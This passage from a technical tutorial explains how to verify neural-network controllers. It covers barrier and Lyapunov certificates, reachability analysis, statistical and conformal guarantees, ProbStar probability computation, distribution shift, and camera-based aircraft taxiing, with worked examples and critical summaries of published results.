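Here f is the closed loop's equation of motion and ∇B lists the slopes of B in each state variable, so ∇B · f is the rate at which B changes along a run. For a run to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise through zero, but B is falling wherever it equals zero.

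Take a plant with one state variable, x′ = −x + u, where u is the output of a network and always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Runs start within |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. Let B = x² − 2.25, which is zero at |x| = 1.5. At the starting states B is at most −1.25, and at the unsafe states it is at least 1.75. The rate of change of B is 2x · x′ = −2x² + 2xu. At |x| = 1.5 this is at most −4.5 + 1.5 = −3, so no run ever crosses |x| = 1.5 to reach an unsafe state.

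The proof uses only one fact about the network, the bound on its output. Any bound below 1.5 would work, and the network could be any size. How often the network updates its command doesn't matter either, because an old command obeys the same bound. Most of the certificates below depend on how the command varies with the state, so their proofs assume a controller that reacts continuously or, in a discrete-time model, at every step.

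### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that runs converge to a target state. It must be zero at the target, be positive everywhere else, and decrease along every run except at the target. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this.

In the example, the bound on the output is not enough to prove convergence to zero. A network that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the bound, but x then settles at 0.5. If instead |u| ≤ 0.5|x|, the command shrinks as the state approaches zero. Then V = x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2xu ≤ −x², which is negative except at x = 0, so every run converges to zero.

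The conditions often hold only in a region around the target, and a run might leave that region before it converges. The guarantee therefore covers only a level set, the states with V ≤ c, that fits inside the region. Since V keeps falling, no run that starts in the level set can leave it. The level set is part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which runs converge to the target. If the level set contains no unsafe states, V also proves that these runs are safe.

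### Fitting a formula to simulations

Tuncali and colleagues looked for a barrier certificate for a car that drives at constant speed while a network steers it along a straight line. The state has two variables, the distance d from the line and the angle θ to it. They assumed a quadratic function such as W = a·d² + b·d·θ + c·θ² and simulated some runs. At each recorded state, d and θ are known, so the conditions that W be positive and decreasing are linear inequalities in a, b and c. A linear program then finds values of a, b and c that satisfy them all.

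This covers only the recorded states, so they used dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, to search the whole region outside the starting set for a state where W does not fall. If dReal found one, they simulated a run from it, added the new inequalities and fitted W again. Once dReal found none, they chose a level ℓ for which the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contained all starting states and no unsafe ones, which gave the certificate B = W − ℓ.

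The starting states lay within 1 unit of distance and about 11 degrees of the line, and states beyond 5 units or almost 90 degrees were unsafe. The certified ellipse lies between the two rectangles formed by these limits. For networks of 10 to 1,000 neurons, the procedure took between 32 and 746 seconds on average. Larger networks did not always take longer, since the network with 300 neurons took 746 seconds and the one with 1,000 took 153.

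If the linear program has no solution, or the number of rounds runs out, the procedure ends without a conclusion, and the system may still be safe. For example, suppose every run of a two-variable system starts in a square that reaches 1 unit from the origin in each direction and heads straight for the origin, and everything outside a square that reaches 1.3 units is unsafe. The system is safe because no run leaves the first square. But any ellipse that contains that square extends at least √2 ≈ 1.41 units along one of the axes, so no quadratic certificate exists.

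Using a higher-degree polynomial doesn't always help. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) cites proofs that some very simple systems converge from every state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

### Training a network as the certificate

Chang and colleagues therefore use a neural network for V. A learner adjusts its weights by gradient descent to minimise, over a set of sampled states, the average of

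max(0, −V) + max(0, V′)

plus V(0)², where V′ is the rate of change of V along a run and 0 is the target. Then dReal searches for a state that violates the conditions, and any it finds join the training set. Learner and solver take turns until the solver finds nothing.

dReal's finding that no violation exists is reliable. A violation it reports may hold only within a small tolerance, but a false one just adds a harmless training point. *PolarNet* (2026) describes several later methods that use this learner-falsifier scheme, and others that repeatedly estimate and expand the region of attraction during training.

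For a pendulum with two state variables, dReal confirmed the conditions within a disc of radius 6 around the upright position, except in a small ball at its centre. The guaranteed region of attraction is the largest level set of V that fits inside this disc. Training took 25.5 and the check 0.6, presumably in seconds, though the paper gives no unit. For a balancing robot with two links and four state variables, training took 6,000 and the check 458, and the conditions held only up to a distance of 0.5. For this robot and a ducted fan with six variables, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so these two results are weaker than the pendulum's.

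They trained the controller along with V, but it was almost always linear. The network was the certificate, not the controller.

### What a few violations do to a proof

A candidate that meets the conditions at 99.9% of states does not prove safety, because a run can escape through a single gap in the boundary, and the dynamics may carry many runs towards that gap. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends the first stage of its training when fewer than 1% of the states produced by its counterexample search violate the condition. This is a sensible point to begin refinement, but the candidate is still unproven at that stage.

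Nearly every method has violations close to the target. V stops falling at the target, so its rate of change nearby is almost zero, and a numerical check can't reliably tell it from zero. For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues left out a ball of radius 0.2 around the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, find a worse problem there. The earlier method does not ensure that the controller gives the right command at the target, so the system may not be able to rest there, and the claim of convergence is unsound.

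Their own controller gives the right command at the target by construction. They also exclude a small level set V ≤ c₁ from the check, instead of a ball, and verify that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. If no run can leave the region they examine, every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the small set in finite time and stays there. This property, called practical stability, is enough for most machines.

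A proof of convergence to the exact target needs a separate argument inside the gap. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) supplies one for an iron ball held in the air by a magnet, a system with three state variables. Very close to the target, the control loop behaves like a linear system whose eigenvalues show that small deviations die out. dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions on the wider region.

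### Training the controller and its certificate together

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) presents what it claims is the first neural controller trained together with a neural Lyapunov function. Its verifier solves a mixed-integer program to find the states with the largest violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Training then either adds these states to the data or reduces the largest violation directly. The method worked on pendulums and on quadrotors in two and three dimensions.

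This kind of training needs a good initial controller, because a poor one produces counterexamples faster than training can remove them. Many methods first train the network to copy a standard linear controller. In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced that step with a stage based on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the target, below 1 throughout the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. Training towards such a function gives a running estimate of the region. Half of the training states come from inside this estimate and half from where the function is close to 1. The training area grows to include the paths of runs that converge. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

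The table compares the resulting regions with the largest from three earlier methods, which work in discrete time. The volumes mix units such as metres and radians, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System (state variables) | Volume of region | Largest earlier volume | Proof with α,β-CROWN | Proof with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 58 | 20 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
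| Pendulum with strong motor (2) | 2,947 | 488 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 306 | 0.93 | 76,443 s | no result |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (6) | 6.6 million | 45 | 209,504 s, only that no run leaves V ≤ 0.2 | not reported |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions (12) | 1.2 billion | none | none | not reported |

The largest system here with a full proof has four state variables, and that proof took 21 hours. The largest gains in volume are for the quadrotors, but nobody has proved those regions. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged. If those samples were independent, we can be 95% confident that at most about three starts in a million fail to converge. But a longer search often found states where V does not fall.

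A proof can therefore fail because of a flaw in the certificate. In the cart-pole example, all sampled runs converged after the first training stage alone, but every attempt to verify the certificate failed. After the second stage, every attempt succeeded.

A certificate avoids the repeated passes through the network that probably made the ARCH-COMP version of this problem hard. However, it requires a condition to hold over a whole region of states, for a controller that reacts continuously.

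Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, reduce the work by building V so that one condition holds automatically. One of their forms is

V(x) = ReLU(h(x) − h(0)) + ε · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where h is a network and ε a small positive number. The first term is never negative and is zero at the target. The second is positive everywhere else. Only the fall of V still needs a proof, which they obtain by cutting the region into cells and solving a mixed-integer program for each. They tested this on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

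The models move in discrete steps, so a run could jump over a boundary without touching it. The method therefore finds the lowest value of V among all states outside the verified region that one step could reach. A run that starts in a level set below that value can't jump out of the region, because V falls at every step.

### Turning the conditions into bounds

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how α,β-CROWN checks such conditions. The program needs a computation graph, a sequence of simple operations that computes the number whose sign must be checked from the state. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function, the graph runs the controller and the plant for one step, evaluates V at the new state, and subtracts V at the old one. In continuous time, extra nodes compute the gradient of V. The program then applies bound propagation and splitting to the whole graph, as it does to a network.

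α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but level sets are curved. The condition "if V(x) < ρ, then V falls" therefore becomes "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls", which α,β-CROWN checks at every state in a box around the level set. In discrete time, it also checks that the next state stays inside the box.

The tutorial writes barrier certificates with the opposite sign, so that h ≥ 0 on the safe set, and requires

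h′ ≥ −α · h wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive number α. Then h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, so it never becomes negative. For the one-variable example, take h = 2.25 − x² and α = 1. The condition becomes x² − 2xu + 2.25 ≥ 0. On the box |x| ≤ 2, x² is at least 0 and 2xu is at most 2, so the left side is at least 0.25. Plain intervals prove it without a single split.

Real systems are harder, partly because the continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's motion, and straight-line bounds on products are loose. The discrete-time condition needs no gradient, which makes it feasible to verify the six-variable quadrotor. Because the bounds are differentiable, training can also raise them over whole pieces of the region instead of correcting V at single states. According to the tutorial, a quadrotor certificate trained this way was five times faster to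 verify than one trained on counterexamples.

VNN-COMP now has a Lyapunov benchmark for the same quadrotor. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, which removes the trigonometric functions. A proof on the benchmark therefore applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

### Computing the exact boundary

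Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes which states are safe without first guessing a certificate. Let l(x) be the distance from the failure set, negative inside it. The value v(x, t) is the lowest l along the worst run that starts at x at time t and ends at the horizon T. This is the robustness value of "always l ≥ 0" under the worst possible disturbance. The states with v ≤ 0 are those from which failure is possible.

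The computation runs backwards from v(x, T) = l(x). One short step earlier, the value is the smaller of l(x) and the lowest value among the states a disturbance could produce by the end of the step. As the steps shrink, this rule becomes the differential equation that gives the method its name.

In the one-variable example, we treat the network's output as a disturbance of at most 0.5 and set l = 2 − |x|. From |x| = 1.2, the state can only move inwards, so the value is 0.8. From |x| below 0.5, the disturbance can push |x| towards 0.5 but not past it, so the value approaches 1.5 as the horizon grows. Every state with |x| < 2 is safe, so the barrier certificate at 1.5 was correct but covered only part of the safe set.

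This approach requires a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, six need a trillion, and the 12-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴. Values between grid points are approximations, so a strict proof also requires a bound on their error.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends the method to controllers that receive a wrong estimate of the state. It treats the estimation error as another disturbance with known limits. If the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds its commands over all possible estimates at each grid point, and the method then assumes the worst command within those bounds.

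They tried this on a rover that steers around obstacles in the dark while the error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. The grid had 100 million points across three state variables and time. For a five-second horizon, bounding the network took about 30 minutes and computing the values took about 20 seconds. With a conventional controller, ten thousand random runs from each grid state missed many of the unsafe states the method found.

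In a simpler test with one obstacle, the set of states that the tool NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, which required NNV to convert its result back to an axis-aligned box after every step.

These computations also have a finite horizon. They give an answer for unlimited time only if the values stop changing as the horizon grows, as they do in the one-variable example. The values can't stop changing for the rover in the dark, because the error keeps growing. Lin and colleagues instead compute how long the rover can safely drive from each state before it has to switch on its headlights, which reset the error to zero.

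## How probable is a violation?

Reachability analysis and certificates don't distinguish a failure that happens once in a million drives from one that happens every day. To tell them apart, engineers need a probability distribution over the starting states and disturbances. The robustness value ρ of a run is then a random variable, and the risk depends on how its low values are distributed.

### Three measures of risk

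The violation probability is the share of runs with ρ below zero. The 5% quantile is the value that marks off the worst 5% of runs. The conditional value at risk at 5% is the average of ρ over those worst runs. Two cruise controllers show why the choice matters:

| Share of runs | ρ with controller A (m) | ρ with controller B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.5 | −52 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 15 | 15 |

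Controllers A and B both break the distance rule in 2% of runs, and both have a 5% quantile of 1 m. When A breaks the rule, it falls half a metre short, which is harmless, but B falls short by the full 52 m required at 30 m/s, which means a collision. The average over the worst 5% of runs shows this difference, since it is (2 · (−0.5) + 3 · 1)/5 = 0.4 m for A and (2 · (−52) + 3 · 1)/5 = −20.2 m for B.

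*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies risk measures to STL requirements. A positive conditional value at risk implies that fewer than 5% of runs violate the requirement, because the average of the worst 5% is never above the quantile. Some runs can still violate it, as controller A shows. The average is the hardest of the three to bound from samples. Unless ρ has a known lower limit, one extremely bad kind of run can change the average greatly without appearing in the sample.

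### Counting violations

Statistical model checking simulates N independent runs and uses the share p̂ that violate the requirement as an estimate of the true probability p. To find how many runs this takes, write E for the expected value. For any s > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · E[e^(sN(p̂ − p))] ≤ e^(−sNε + s²N/8)

The first step is Markov's inequality. The second is Hoeffding's lemma, by which each run contributes a factor of at most e^(s²/8) because its result is either 0 or 1. The bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). Doubling it covers errors in both directions, and setting the result equal to α gives

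N = ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the required number of runs N is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445. N does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, which is the method's main advantage over reachability analysis. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Hoeffding's bound is loose when violations are rare. If the violation probability is p, the chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about ln(20)/N, which is the 3/N rule used earlier for falsification. For example, 299 runs without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Clopper-Pearson intervals extend this exact binomial calculation to samples that contain violations. For 5 violations in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, while Hoeffding's bound gives 0.5% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points.

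In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) used Clopper-Pearson bounds to verify three systems controlled by neural networks: a car climbing out of a valley, a two-legged robot and a levitating magnet. Their program tests whether the probability that a system satisfies an STL formula is above a threshold. It simulates runs in batches and stops once the chance of a wrong answer, calculated from the binomial distribution, falls below a chosen α.

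Zarei and colleagues say the robot's controller, which has two layers of 400 neurons, was too large for the reachability tools of the time. The robot had to walk a given distance within five seconds without falling, drifting sideways or tilting too far. Its probability of success was between 88% and 98% for a distance of 2.4, and between 80% and 88% for 3.0. These figures treat the thresholds as permitted failure rates, which is how the paper introduces them, although its results table labels them as success rates. No test of the robot needed more than about 160 runs on average. The results for the car are less clear, because the text places the deadline that the car meets 90% of the time between 7 and 10 seconds, but the table has the same answer for the 7-second and 10-second deadlines.

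Few runs were enough because the thresholds were modest and the true probabilities were not very close to them. However, the stopping rule can push the real error rate above α. A Clopper-Pearson bound has its stated confidence when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but the rule checks the bound after every batch, and each check is another chance of a wrong answer. Zarei and colleagues repeated each test 100 times, and in one case with a target error rate of 1%, two of the repetitions disagreed with the majority. They attribute this to the small number of repetitions, which is possible, but the repeated checking could also explain it.

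### Failures too rare to count

If a failure has probability p, estimating p by counting failures in N runs gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling and splitting can greatly reduce this number.

Importance sampling simulates from a different distribution, one that makes failures common, and corrects for the change. Each failing run counts with a weight equal to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Suppose a car fails whenever a gust of wind W exceeds 4.75, and W has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure probability is about one in a million. If the simulation instead draws W from a normal distribution with mean 4.75, half of the runs fail, and each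 failing run has the weight

e^(−4.75·W + 4.75²/2)

The average of these weights, with zeros for the runs that pass, estimates the original probability. About 540 runs now give a standard error of 10%.

The method depends on knowing where the failures are. If gusts below −4.75 also cause failures, the true probability is twice as high, but the same 540 runs would almost certainly include no such gusts. The estimate would then be half the true value, with a misleadingly small error bar. With many random inputs, the weights can also become so uneven that a few runs determine the result.

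Splitting approaches the failure in stages. A program simulates 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 with the lowest ρ, which might all lie below 9 m. It then makes small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new runs, accepting or rejecting each change so that the new runs follow the original distribution restricted to ρ < 9 m. The 100 new runs with the lowest ρ set the next level, perhaps 6 m. If the sixth level is zero, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from 6,000 runs.

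If all runs within a stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23%. In practice it is larger because many runs descend from the same few. Splitting also uses ρ to identify which runs are close to failure, so a flat or badly scaled ρ misdirects the search, as it does in falsification.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past runs to bound the robustness value of the next one. Suppose 99 independent runs, called calibration runs, have each given a robustness value. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its value is below the fifth smallest calibration value only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which has probability 5% if there are no ties. The new value is therefore at least the fifth smallest calibration value with probability at least 95%. If the fifth smallest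 calibration value is 2 m, the new run keeps the distance rule with probability at least 95%.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule for a score that is high when something goes wrong, such as −ρ. With K calibration scores and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the p-th smallest score, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

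and the brackets mean rounding up. If p is larger than K, the bound is infinite. At least 19 runs are therefore necessary for a 95% guarantee, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million, so conformal prediction does not make rare failures cheap either.

The argument assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the controller. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are runs drawn without replacement from a fixed archive. If the brakes wear down during the calibration runs, exchangeability fails because later runs tend to be worse. Runs chosen by a falsifier are not exchangeable with ordinary drives either.

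The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. For a particular set of 99 runs, the share of future runs with ρ above the fifth smallest value could be higher or lower. If ρ has a continuous distribution, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, which has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. The share is below 95% for about 44% of calibration sets and below 90% for about one in 40.

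An engineer who has only one calibration set may want a guarantee about that set, which the binomial formula provides. With 99 runs, at least 95% of future runs will have values at or above the second smallest calibration value, with 96% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. This stronger guarantee requires using the second smallest value instead of the fifth, which makes the bound looser.

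### Mapping the safe and unsafe conditions

A single bound does not show which conditions cause the trouble. Fan, Qin and Deshmukh (2020), in *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression*, divide the space of starting states and other parameters into regions that satisfy an STL formula, regions that violate it, and an undecided remainder. For each region, their method works as follows:

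1. Simulate runs at randomly drawn parameters and compute ρ for each.
2. Use half of the runs to fit a regression model that predicts ρ from the parameters.
3. Compute the model's prediction errors on the other half, and use conformal prediction to find an error d that a new run stays within with the chosen probability.
4. Find the model's lowest and highest predictions over the region. If the lowest minus d is positive, the region satisfies the formula. If the highest plus d is negative, the region violates it. Otherwise, cut the region into smaller ones and repeat.

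For example, if the model predicts values between 4 and 9 m and d is 1.5 m, ρ lies between 2.5 and 10.5 m with the chosen probability, and the region counts as satisfying.

Fan and colleagues stress that this works with any number of samples, whereas the guarantee from statistical model checking weakens as the sample shrinks. A poor model widens the interval but doesn't lower the probability. In practice, though, 95% intervals need at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer they are infinitely wide. The probability is an average over the region, so a region that counts as satisfying could contain a small pocket where every run fails.

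*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses the same idea to enclose whole trajectories of a system that has a simulator but no usable equations. The method trains a network to predict the trajectory from the starting state, computes the network's reachable set, and enlarges that set by a conformal bound on the prediction error.

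An earlier method computed a separate error bound for each state variable at each time step and divided the permitted failure probability among them. With 12 variables, 100 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each bound could fail with a probability of only 0.05/1,200, which requires about 24,000 calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues instead use one score for each run, the largest error over all variables and steps, so 19 runs are enough in principle. They weight the errors so that variables with large values do not dominate the score. They also train the network to reduce a high quantile of the error instead of the mean squared error, because a few large errors determine how far the set has to grow.

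### QuantiVA and a complete driving system

*QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to Interfuser, which drives a car from sensor data, in the CARLA simulator. Twelve numbers describe each traffic scenario. Eight set the weather, including fog and the height of the sun, and four set quantities such as the other vehicle's speed. The value ρ is the smallest distance between the car and other road users during the run, and it must be at least 0.2 m.

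QuantiVA trains a small network f, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, to predict ρ from the twelve numbers. It then draws K fresh samples and takes the largest prediction error among them as a margin λ. If K satisfies

ε ≥ (2/K) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − η, the network's error exceeds λ in at most a share ε of scenarios. Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 samples. (The exact binomial calculation would need only 688.) Finally, a neural network verifier checks whether f − λ is at least 0.2 m over the whole scenario space. If it is, at most 1% of scenarios break the requirement.

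If the check fails, QuantiVA adds samples, especially where predictions are worst, and trains the network again, for up to six rounds. If the check still fails, it cuts the scenario space in half. It chooses which parameter to cut using SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. Repeating the test until it passes lowers the stated confidence from 99.9% to at least 99.4% after six rounds on the uncut space.

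Interfuser passed in five of nine cases: both versions of an emergency braking scenario, both versions of following a pedestrian, and one of two pedestrian crossings. In two of these, the network check succeeded over the whole scenario space. In the other three, at least part of the result rests only on finding no violations among the samples, which gives the same 1% bound but doesn't show how the margins vary across the space. QuantiVA found violations in the remaining four cases. In the failed pedestrian crossing, one cut left 591 violations in one half and 144 in the other.

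Li and colleagues found faults even in scenarios that Interfuser passed. In one emergency braking case, the margin λ was 8.21 m, far too large for such a simple situation, and it fell to 1.32 m after QuantiVA divided the scenarios by the sun's height. When they examined the runs, they found that the car sometimes stopped in the middle of the road because it detected a red light at a distant junction. In other runs it reacted to a red light that did not exist, or braked repeatedly at the same stop line. A collision test would miss these faults because stopping keeps the car away from other cars.

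The 1% bound applies to the share of simulated scenarios that end in a collision, so it gives little information about how often collisions happen in traffic. Even if the simulated scenarios were distributed as they are in real traffic, one collision in 100 emergency stops would be far too many.

### Carrying a distribution through the network

Reachability analysis can also give the probability of a violation, without sampling. When it uses star sets, it represents each state as x = c + Vα, where c is a fixed centre, V is a matrix and the coefficients α satisfy linear inequalities. *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives these coefficients a Gaussian distribution and calls the result a ProbStar. On each piece where a ReLU network is linear, the output depends linearly on the same coefficients. The outputs that violate the requirement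 on that piece therefore correspond to a set of inequalities on α, and their probability is the probability that α satisfies those inequalities.

Suppose x = 0.5 + 0.5α, where α has a standard normal distribution and the input set covers −3 ≤ α ≤ 3. A neuron outputs ReLU(x), and outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. For α below −1, the output is zero and safe. For larger α, the output is 0.5 + 0.5α, which exceeds 1.5 when α > 2. The violation probability within the input set is P(2 < α ≤ 3), or 2.14%. Another 0.27% of the distribution lies outside the input set, which the analysis does not cover, so the total violation probability is between 2.14% and 2.41%.

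That unexamined share can be much larger than the computed violation probability. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues apply ProbStars to ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. For one network and property, their tool computed 376,352 output sets in about 21 minutes and found a violation probability of 9.07 in a million. But about 1.3% of the Gaussian distribution lay outside the input set, so the upper bound for the whole distribution is also about 1.3%. A faster version, which discards sets with a probability below one in 100,000, took under four minutes, but its upper bound within the input set was 5.4%, too loose to be useful for a failure this rare.

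For the same network, ten million random samples gave an estimate of 0.4 in a million, or four violations. If the exact result were right for the distribution sampled, we would expect about 91, and the gap is too large to be chance. Either the samples came from a different distribution or one of the two calculations is wrong. Tran and colleagues present the case as showing how many samples it takes to estimate the probability of rare failures.

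The later ProbStar Temporal Logic computes the probability of a requirement with deadlines. Every reachable set in the sequence uses the same α, so the method retains which states at one step lead to which states at the next. It rewrites a formula as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities on α. Alternatives can overlap, so the probability that at least one holds is

P(S₁) + P(S₂) − P(S₁ and S₂)

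for two alternatives, and for n alternatives the formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms. StarV can compute lower and upper bounds instead. It accepts piecewise linear networks and, in a closed loop, plants with linear dynamics, so the cruise control car needs a version without air drag.

*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) computes the probability that the car falls below the safe distance and stays below it for five more steps. The probability is about 3.4 in a billion if the fall begins within the first 10 steps, 1.9% within 20 and 1.2% within 30. The last two figures cannot both be right for the same formula and starting set, because any run that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30.

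For another cruise control requirement, StarV gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 at 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The neurosymbolic method from 2023 shows that every run from the starting set satisfies the requirement, with a value of at least 24. The remaining 5% is therefore probably the part of the Gaussian distribution outside the starting set, not runs that fail. StarV took 29 seconds for 50 steps, and the older method took 357.

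*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also computes a guaranteed range, but for a single network without a plant. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, divides the input space with regression trees, and refines the division, prioritizing regions by probability. The total probability of the regions proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of those proved unsafe is an upper bound.

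### When the road differs from the data

All these probabilities refer to the distribution that was sampled or assumed. Distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the conditions in which the system operates. For example, fog might appear in 5% of calibration drives and 20% of drives after deployment.

Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most τ, a bound that holds with probability 98% on the calibration distribution holds with at least 98% − τ on the other. To guarantee 1 − ε after the shift, Hashemi and colleagues calibrate m runs with the smaller failure probability

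ε̄ = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ)

With 999 runs and no shift, the 95% bound is the fiftieth smallest robustness value. Allowing for a shift of τ = 0.03 moves the bound to the nineteenth smallest value, and τ = 0.045 moves it to the fourth smallest. If τ is 0.05 or more, no finite bound exists for any number of runs. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the approach as suited to moderate shifts, but a failure probability of one in a million would require a shift smaller than one in a million.

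In the fog example, the total variation distance between the two sets of driving conditions is 0.15, so this method cannot give a 95% bound. If engineers know that only the amount of fog has changed, they can instead weight the calibration runs. Each foggy run gets the weight 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each clear run 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for STL formulas learned from data, and estimates the weights from a small set of deployment runs. Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee, and weighting cannot correct for conditions absent from the calibration data, such as snow.

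Hashemi and colleagues leave the user to supply τ. Measuring it directly takes a lot of data from the real system. For conformal bounds on ρ, knowing the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of ρ is enough. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, estimating the real system's distribution to within 0.01 everywhere, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445 runs, the same number as under Hoeffding's bound. Anyone with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly, without τ.

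When real runs are scarce, engineers can calculate the largest shift for which the result still holds. If two of 999 simulated runs violate the requirement, the third smallest value is positive, and the 95% guarantee holds for any shift up to about τ = 0.046. Simulated runs alone cannot show whether the real shift is smaller than that, because it depends on how well the simulator matches the machine and its surroundings.

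## What can be guaranteed when the system acts on camera images?

A taxiing aircraft might be required to stay within 8 metres of the centreline. If it steers by camera, the network's input is a picture that depends not only on the aircraft's position but also on the weather, the time of day, tyre marks and worn paint. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there are no established methods for modelling the range of real pictures a system might encounter. Without a model of the camera, reachability tools can't connect one control step to the next.

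A common example is an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle to the centreline). An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimates were off by 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on average across 11,108 test pictures.

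*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) groups methods for verifying systems that act on camera images into three types. The first replaces the camera with a model that generates images. The second assumes a limit on the neural network's errors and proves that the system is safe within that limit. The third replaces both the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities.

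### Replacing the camera with a picture generator

For simple scenes, geometry is enough to relate the system's position to the image. In a pinhole camera with a focal length of f pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the middle of the image. If f = 400 and an aircraft is parallel to the centreline and 2 m away from it, the point on the line 20 m ahead appears 40 pixels off centre. The formula gives the position of the painted line but doesn't account for shadows across it.

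In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) learned the generator from data by training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Their taxiing network takes greyscale pictures of only 8 by 16 pixels.

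The generator's inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two extra numbers for other variation, such as the position of the dashes in the centreline. Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway then goes as follows:

1. Cut the possible offsets and headings into 128 by 128 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees.
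2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the two extra numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach one step later.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. Katz and colleagues proved this for all offsets on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues also proved that every aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

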